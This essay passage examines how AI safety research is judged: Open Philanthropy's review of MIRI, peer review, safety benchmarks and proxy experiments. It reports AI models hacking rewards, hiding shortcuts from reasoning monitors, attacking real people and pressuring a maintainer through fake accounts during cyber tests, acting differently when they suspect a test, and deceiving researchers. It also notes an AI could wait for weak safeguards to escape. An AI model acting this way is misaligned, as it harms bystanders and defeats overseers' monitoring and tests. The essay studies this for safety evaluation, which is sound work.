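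It is harder to say which intermediate tests researchers should provide, because a bad test can be worse than none. Karnofsky had treated the institute's lack of expert supporters as a strong sign that experts had good arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he found that most of their colleagues had little interest in the question or avoided it for fear of seeming unserious. He expected them to ignore or attack Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, since its message was close to the institute's, and he was very surprised when it was well received. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. If so, the institute would have lacked expert supporters whether it was right or wrong, so their absence was little evidence against it.

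Karnofsky still thought that people should be more careful about projects without feedback, and that many of those who worry about AI do not take feedback seriously enough. He also thought donors with little time could defensibly stay with charities that can measure their results. A weaker version of his argument holds. Researchers who cannot get feedback on their final goal should look hard for tests that would come out differently if they were wrong, and a donor can reasonably hold it against them if they do not.

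### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016

In 2016 Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, tried to judge MIRI's research directly. It published a long account of how it did so because it and others had found MIRI unusually difficult to assess.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour the work of newer staff, to learn what one more employee might contribute. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, before anyone has calculated a distant digit of π, it seems reasonable to give a 5 the same chance as a 3, even though the digit is already fixed. The fifth was about how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

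The four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers in detail. These papers also had eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up its fifth result and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make advanced AI safer. Karnofsky, Dewey, the lead investigator Nick Beckstead and the advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

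The review assessed whether MIRI was working on the right problems and how much progress it had made. The advisors generally did not think that solving these problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Ten years later, companies build the most capable AI systems this way, so the advisors' doubts look well founded.

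Most reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive as progress. The advisors' discussion suggested that all five results together were about what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. This was a harsh verdict on an organisation that spent about $2 million a year, but it applied only to a sample that favoured newer staff.

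Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, and admitted it could have argued for any yearly figure from nothing to $1.5 million. Its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. It thought its own judgement might be wrong, partly because Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It wanted more researchers in the field and a wider range of approaches. It also gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and for the time its staff had spent on the review.

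### What MIRI's prediction did to the test

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, to predict what the reviewers would say. Soares gave each of four papers an 8% to 25% chance of a "good" external review, with an average of about 16%. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he thought reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

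If Soares was right, Open Philanthropy could not have learned much from the review. The table compares his view with a more hopeful one, in which reviewers usually recognise good work. The 15% figure is close to his average, and the other figures are illustrative.

| | Soares is right | Reviewers recognise good work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of impressing a reviewer with real progress | 15% | 70% |
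| Chance of impressing a reviewer without it | 5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio if the reviewer is unimpressed | 1.1 against MIRI | 3.2 against MIRI |
| Likelihood ratio if the reviewer is impressed | 3 in favour of MIRI | 14 in favour of MIRI |

Someone might start out thinking that MIRI was equally likely to have made progress or not. If reviewers recognise good work, one bad review would make that person 76% confident that MIRI had not made progress, but only 53% confident if Soares was right. More reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent. Even on Soares's view, eight unimpressed reviewers would then multiply the odds that MIRI had made no progress by 2.4. But if all eight were unimpressed because they lacked the same background knowledge, their reviews would be little more evidence than one review.

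Different papers would have made a better test. Soares put at least a 40% chance on a good review for one result that Open Philanthropy did not send to reviewers. If the reviewers had disliked that result, the ratio would have been about 1.6 against MIRI instead of 1.1.

A group with nothing to show also has a reason to warn a funder that reviewers will not understand its work, and it will usually be right about the reviews. A correct prediction therefore should not count in the group's favor. If a funder accepts the warning without other evidence, any group with weak work can use the same excuse.

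The best response to the excuse that reviewers need more time and discussion is to give them both. Soares had made this argument, but Dewey spent 100 hours on the subject, had many conversations with MIRI's staff and remained unconvinced. This counts against MIRI more than a lukewarm report from a busy professor does. Christiano, who also knew the subject well, was optimistic, which counts in MIRI's favor. A funder could also check the reviewers by mixing in a few older papers whose importance is now clear. If the reviewers were unimpressed by those as well, Soares's warning would deserve more weight.

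Soares also made predictions that reviews could prove wrong. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs of a paper and could not confirm its main result. The reviewer suspected that MIRI could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications. He was too pessimistic about the paper on programs that reason about themselves. He had given it only a 10% chance of a good review, but its outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Predictions this specific are much more useful than a general warning, because a funder can see where they went wrong.

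MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called most of the criticisms reasonable. But it said that two of the papers had led directly to a more important result, logical induction, and that this made it more confident than the reviewers that the earlier work was worthwhile. Others would soon be able to read the new paper and judge for themselves.

### The larger grant and MIRI's later verdict

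Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and guarantees that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If such a trader could spot a pattern in the digits of π that the prices never reflected, the trader could profit from it forever, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

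In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant and not far below what Open Philanthropy had decided against giving in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

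It makes sense for one good review to matter more than one bad one. On Soares's view of reviewers, an enthusiastic review favours MIRI by a factor of 3, while an unimpressed one counts against it by only 1.1. But a funder also has to count the reviewers who were not enthusiastic. If ten specialists judged the same work independently and only one liked it, the other nine reviews would almost cancel the good one, leaving a combined ratio of 1.1 in MIRI's favour.

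The new review also provided mainly evidence of technical quality, which was not quite what Open Philanthropy had asked for. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said that, to renew the grant after two years, it would probably need a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other new benefit. It was still sceptical of the research on balance, but it now saw a more robust case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. That can be a good reason to fund the work, but it does not mean that MIRI had reduced the risk any further.

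MIRI's leaders later became pessimistic about their own research. In 2018 they said they would keep most results from new projects private, so outside reviewers could no longer check them. In December 2020 they reported that these projects, begun in 2017, had made limited progress. In January 2024 they said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that MIRI would put policy and public communication first.

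An organisation is more believable when it admits disappointing results, at the risk of losing donors, than when it reports success. But MIRI's verdict does not prove that the 2016 reviewers were right, because the projects that disappointed its leaders were mostly newer than the papers they reviewed, and a shortage of time does not make the mathematics wrong. The verdict does fit the advisors' warning that the work would be of little use if powerful AI came soon and through deep learning.

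### Peer review and the field's distance from universities

Open Philanthropy had to organise its own review of MIRI's work because few journals or conferences had suitable reviewers. Many AI safety researchers still work outside the academic system, and a new debate in late 2025 and 2026 concerned whether this lowers their standards. This is one of several doubts about how well the field corrects itself. The bluntest is Richard Ngo's charge that safety research is a "fake field".

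Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains its own researchers, raises money from a small circle of donors and publishes much of its work on its own internet forums. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism more credible. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary academic venues. They told him they did not know how to write such papers, that they were too busy, or that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

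This causes problems. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers, keep reinventing existing methods. The problem is worse at AI companies, because the people who decide what to publish have a commercial interest in the decision. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If a company publishes mainly its reassuring results, outsiders will see mostly reassuring results even if its models are unsafe.

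The main defence of working this way is speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then the models in it may be out of date. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and enough of them pass the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has published a statement condemning the practice. But researchers can publish quickly without skipping review, by putting a paper online the day they finish it and having it reviewed afterwards, as most people in machine learning already do.

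In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a journal that would try to provide better reviews quickly. It will begin with theoretical work, including the kind that MIRI did, because machine learning conferences tend to prefer papers that raise benchmark scores. A follow-up, *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), proposes paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $1,500 for writing an excellent review of a 20-page paper within two weeks, along with a summary for readers. The journal would print the summary with the paper so that readers could see the reviewers' doubts as well as their decision. The organisers tried a cheaper version at a 2025 conference, where it cost about $850 per paper and caused very little conflict between authors and reviewers.

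The founders admit that the journal could fail, or become one more place where researchers chase status. Paying reviewers could also look like another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some readers wanted the journal to accept speculative philosophy, which MacKinlay and Riedel fear would make a new journal look less rigorous. Others asked about replications, which repeat someone else's experiment to see whether the result is the same. The journal doesn't plan to publish these at first. That is reasonable for a journal of theory, but it leaves experimental work without one of the best checks outsiders can make.

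Peer review is better at finding mistakes than at judging whether research reduces a risk. In 2016 an outside reviewer found gaps in MIRI's proofs that its staff had missed, but 100 hours of study and a day-long meeting did not settle whether the proofs mattered for AI safety. A funder can therefore fairly require expert review as a check for errors, as long as other applicants face the same rule. Journal acceptance would not show that a project had made a loss of control less likely.

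Requiring publication could also make some of the work less useful. Soares argued that nonprofits like MIRI are useful partly because they can study problems that fit badly into academic life. Researchers who needed journal papers to keep their funding would drift towards problems that fit well. A funder can avoid this by paying for reviews directly and letting researchers publish wherever they like. The new journal expects to pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper on average. At that price, reviewing the four papers that Open Philanthropy sent out in 2016 would have cost about $12,000, or 2.4% of the grant.

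## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Expert review is slow, and reviewers often disagree. A benchmark is easier for funders and companies to use because it gives them a number they can compare with last year's or a rival's.

A safety benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring how an AI system handles them. Researchers usually produce a score like this:

1. They write or collect the tasks, for example 100 requests for help with a crime.
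2. They run the model on every task and save its answers.
3. A grader marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help", or another AI model.
4. They combine the marks. If the model refused 95 of the 100 requests, it scores 95%.

Small differences between scores are often due to chance. A model that refuses 95 of 100 test requests could have a true refusal rate from about 89% to 98%. The grader can also be wrong. A program that looks for "I can't help" would pass an answer that began with those words and then explained how to pick a lock.

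A bigger problem is that a model that refuses these requests may still be unsafe. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written driving test is a good test of whether people know the rules of the road but a poor test of whether they will drive home drunk. Similarly, a refusal score might be a good measure of whether a chatbot recognises a crudely worded criminal request and still provide no evidence about whether an agent would switch off its own monitoring.

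A benchmark can also start out valid and later stop measuring safety. According to Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. Suppose a company pays its engineers a bonus for a higher refusal score, and they train the model to refuse any request containing the word "poison". The score reaches 100%, but the model still helps criminals who avoid the word as much as it did before, and it now refuses a parent who uses the word when asking what to do for a child who has swallowed bleach.

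### Scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was, a criticism now central to this debate. If so, a company could build a larger model, get higher safety scores and advertise the result as safety research, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

To test this, they first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the models:

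capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The combined score captured about 71% of the variation across all twelve benchmarks. A large Mixtral model scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from a capability test. They treated anything under 40% as low.

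| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
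| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The benchmarks at the top mostly test what a model knows. A more capable model is better at recognising that lying is wrong, just as it is better at chemistry. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model does, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues count both correlations as "low", which is a little misleading, since −66.8% is a strong correlation in the wrong direction. But the negative correlation does mean that a company could not improve its sycophancy score just by building a larger model, so an improvement would be more impressive.

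Two measures of the same property can also give different results. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Suppose one model always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while another always claims 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because it also improves with accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

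A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If a chatbot gives less dangerous medical advice because it knows more medicine, its users are safer. But a score that rises with every larger model would have risen without any safety research. Suppose a company releases a larger model with new safety training, and its truthfulness score goes from 60 to 75. If the larger model would have scored 73 without the training, the training accounts for two points. The company can measure this effect by training the same model with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score can be useful for comparing methods on a single model.

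They tested models that are now old and small, so the exact correlations may have changed. Their main recommendation was that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. This takes little work and would let a funder see whether a high score is likely to reflect more than the model's capability.

Later work has found problems that a correlation cannot reveal. For example, a model's score can depend on what it expects from the grader. *Why do models task game* examined models that satisfy the wording of a task without doing what the user wanted, and found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on what it believed about oversight and how capable the grader was. A test with a visibly careful grader could therefore make the model look more honest than it is in ordinary use.

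Graders are another weak point, because both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting when a model has cheated (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). Efroni planted shortcuts in a set of coding tasks so that software could automatically detect whether a model had used one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, although a model that avoids the planted shortcuts might still find others.

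### What a review of 210 benchmarks found

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the most thorough survey of these problems. They classified each benchmark by the kinds of risk it covered, how it turned results into a measure of risk, and how it connected its scores to real-world harm. They did this by hand and describe their counts as indicative, so a few percentage points either way should not matter.

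The first criticism is that benchmarks mostly test for failures that researchers already know about. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested for familiar problems such as biased answers or well-known tricks for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Another 33 covered new versions of problems that researchers expected, and five covered faults that machine learning specialists had documented but safety tests usually left out. Only two could reveal a failure nobody had anticipated. This is especially bad for judging long-horizon risk, since nobody has yet seen how a system far more capable than today's would fail.

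Even current models can have abilities that nobody has tested for. Cheng notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. People did not know this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

Yu and colleagues also criticise how benchmarks measure risk. Risk depends on how often something goes wrong and how bad it is, but they found that 166 of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used. On a benchmark that only counts failures, a model that swears at ten users scores worse than one that helps a single user make a nerve agent.

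Their third criticism is that scores are only loosely connected to real harm. Halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the abuse its users see. About two-thirds of the benchmarks tested a single exchange with the model, though people who want something harmful often keep asking, and an agent may work for hours.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, mainly that benchmark designers should state which risks they leave out, search for unfamiliar failures, justify their severity scales, report their uncertainty, draw test cases from real use, and keep revising the tests with the people whom AI systems affect. They also want designers to estimate how much harm a given score implies. In their copyright example, a platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and about 1% of them are attempts to extract protected text. GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of those attempts, 0.2% of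 the resulting infringements lead to legal action, and the average award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives an expected cost of about $14,000 a year.

The estimate is rough, but someone who disagrees with it can see which number to dispute. A similar calculation for loss of control would be missing almost all of its numbers. Researchers could measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but nobody knows how often a powerful AI system would get a chance to escape control, or how often an attempt would succeed. An average over random situations could also mislead, because an AI system trying to escape could wait for the situation with the weakest safeguards.

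### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google reported an example of Goodhart's law. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text to catch reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that passes a task's checks but defeats its purpose. A coding model might alter a failing test so that it always passes. In one small training run, Google accidentally penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Google did not use this run to build any of its products.

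According to the passage Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), language about such shortcuts became 61% less common during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who watched only the first number would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much more honest.

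If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could have caught 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the later 126, so its detection rate would have fallen from 89% to 64% while shortcuts became more common.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the change. This is only one small run, and another model might respond differently. But it shows that a company can ruin a safety measure by accident and needs a second measure to notice. Google noticed the problem only because it had checked the solutions as well as the reasoning.

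### The UK institute's tests of newer models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing how well several models could hack into a simulated network. It had left them connected to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those runs, out of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

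Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied the incident for the institute. They replayed it in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack every time. Yet when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked it about the attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

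Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well on a benchmark question about whether the attack was acceptable. Ren and colleagues found the same gap between knowing what is ethical and behaving ethically, but much more was at stake here than in a conversation with a chatbot.

The researchers then built a larger test of 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on it. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models had held back in the other runs.

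| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
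| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might have attacked. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, though they gave better reasons when they held back.

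The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Anthropic's later models, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. The later models were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks people are watching might behave differently in real use. Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

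Suppose a newer model attacked in 1% of runs and mentioned in half of them that it might be in a test. Even if every attack came in the runs where it didn't mention a test, it would have attacked in only 2% of those runs, still far below 60%. Awareness of being tested could then explain the whole improvement only if the model often suspected a test without writing so. That is possible. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a test of alignment while working, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted the idea, so 45% probably overestimates how often it suspected a test during the task.

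Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt, in which case 32% overstates how often it would attack real people. The researchers still recommend taking such attacks seriously, and the original incident supports this, since Mythos 5 had also described its real targets as simulated.

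### What benchmarks are good for

These problems are a reason to be careful with good scores, but testing is still useful. The July incident was discovered because the institute was running a test, although the test was meant to measure hacking ability and it was security staff who noticed unusual data leaving the system. In the 100 simulated challenges that followed, six of the eight models sometimes attempted an attack, so the behavior was not unique to Mythos 5. Without those results, each company could have dismissed the incident as a problem with another company's models.

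Shared benchmarks also let people compare companies. If every developer designs its own tests, each can choose ones its model passes. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran the same simulations on models from six developers, including itself. A company that tests its competitors has an interest in the result, but others can check the result by repeating a shared test.

Test results can also change what a company does. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.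 OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

This is good evidence that OpenAI took the tests seriously, since it gave up a product it could have sold. Imperfect tests are also most useful for decisions like this one, because a model that deceives its testers has a fault, whatever else the tests may have missed. A pass would have been weaker evidence, because the model might have behaved well only during the test. Outsiders also don't know exactly what threshold OpenAI used. And if the company trained its next model until it passed the same tests, Goodhart's law would apply to those tests too.

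### When a score is evidence about long-horizon risk

A good score is evidence about long-horizon risk only if a dangerous model would be likely to get a bad one. Suppose safe models pass a test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass it 20% of the time, a safe model is almost five times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a safe model is only 1.06 times as likely to pass, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety. Designers can test a benchmark by training a model with a hidden fault and seeing whether the benchmark catches it, though an artificial fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

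Designers should also rule out more ordinary explanations for an improvement, such as a rise in capability. To find out whether a model declines to do harm or is unable to, they can make the harmful action easy. GPT-5.5 might not have kept its perfect score if it had had a working account on the target's website.

Testing for awareness is harder. Researchers can compare runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it does not, but they have to judge its suspicion from what it writes, and Google's accident shows how training can break the link between what a model writes and what it does. Making the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work would help. If the attack rate stayed near zero as the signs of a test disappeared, better alignment would become the more likely explanation.

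Companies should keep at least one measure out of training, and preferably let somebody else run it, so that good results are easier to believe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) described a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A result like this is more convincing if the models also avoid planted shortcuts like Efroni's, because software can detect when a model uses one even if the model does not mention it.

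A company can use a benchmark to predict how a model will behave in real use. If it believes a new model is much less likely to attack strangers, it could state before release how many unauthorised actions it expects per million hours of work, and let an outside auditor count them. A model that did well in the simulations but caused as many incidents as its predecessor would discredit the benchmark. A correct prediction would be good evidence about that model and the kinds of work it had done, but the company would still need a separate argument for why the result should hold for strong AI.

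## Experiments that stand in for future systems

Auditors can count how often a released model misbehaves, but nobody can yet take such measurements of strong AI. Some researchers therefore run stand-in experiments, which are studies of present systems arranged to resemble a problem they expect with future ones. Similarly, firefighters train in buildings filled with artificial smoke, which tests whether a crew can find its way out but not whether it could stand the heat. A stand-in experiment gives a real result about today's models, but a separate argument is needed to show that the result applies to strong AI.

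### Sandwiching

People who supervise strong AI will know less than the system they supervise. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed creating this situation on purpose, using models that already outdo people at a particular task. For example, a language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a great deal of debunked medicine. An experiment could test whether people with no medical training can get only sound advice from the model without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors would grade the answers at the end. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts.

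Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure. (Scalable oversight means supervising a system in a way that keeps working when the system is better at the task than its supervisors.)

1. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that its answers are right.
2. The experts check whether the non-experts were right to be convinced.
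3. The researchers change the method of supervision and repeat the experiment, until non-experts succeed at the first attempt on many different tasks.

The last step matters most, because nobody would be able to mark the answers of a strong AI.

Researchers then tried a simple version at Anthropic. Ten hired participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions. Five of them had specialised exam questions. The other five had questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes for a text that would take at least fifteen to read. The participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

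The experiment was very small. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group, leaving four people per task. In the exam group, the excluded person scored 84% without help, while the others averaged 57%. The exclusion is reasonable, since someone who beats the model is not a non-expert. The experiment also used an answer key in place of experts. The assistant's mistakes were unintentional, and participants could often catch them by asking the same question twice, which might not work on a system that was trying to mislead people.

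Applying the result to strong AI assumes that a method that lets amateurs supervise today's models would also let specialists supervise much better ones. But the supervisors of strong AI may lack knowledge that nobody has, while the amateurs lacked knowledge that other people had. The design also needs experts who still outperform the model, and the best models have caught up with specialists on exam questions like these, so researchers now have to look for harder tasks.

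### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Experiments with people are slow, so OpenAI researchers replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model could teach a much more capable one to do a task better than the teacher could. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and record its score, the weak score.
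2. Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. Record the large model's score, the result.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling.

Burns and colleagues then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the small model scores 60, the large model it taught scores 72, and the ceiling is 80, PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the large model's score.

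Burns and colleagues suggest that a large student model can beat the small teacher model whose answers it was trained to copy because it has already learned most of what it needs from the text it was first trained on. If the question is about grammar, the small model's answers only have to indicate that grammar is what the task is about, because the large model can already recognize a grammatical sentence.

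In 2023, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. That rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where the teacher disagreed. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which was bad news because companies rely on such predictions to align their products.

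Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment is probably easier than the real problem. First, GPT-4 had little practice at imitating GPT-2's mistakes, but a future model that has read billions of pages by people may be very good at imitating theirs. It could then learn to say what its supervisors would believe instead of what is true. Second, GPT-4 had read many examples of people doing these tasks well, which made the right answers easier to elicit, but no text shows anyone performing at a superhuman level. Researchers also cannot calculate PGR for a task that people cannot mark, because computing the strong ceiling requires correct answers.

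*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later explained some of this by proving limits on how far the student's error can fall. These limits depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and on what the training rewards. A student that trains for too long also starts to learn the teacher's mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) kept the three-step design but used the teacher's labels only where the student needed them.

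### AI agents that do the research

In April 2026, AI agents got much better results on this problem than people had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the student had four billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

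Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak score were 60 and the ceiling 80, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The comparison was not quite even, since the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. Few funders would object to the extra hours, though, since each cost only about $22.

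The agents' ideas did less well outside the original test. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and programming. One worked on both, while the other failed on programming. They also applied an idea that had scored 0.78 to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the training systems Anthropic uses for its products. The gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's judgements badly, because they tried only one way of asking for them. That may be right, but the best evidence so far from a production system shows no measurable difference from the method.

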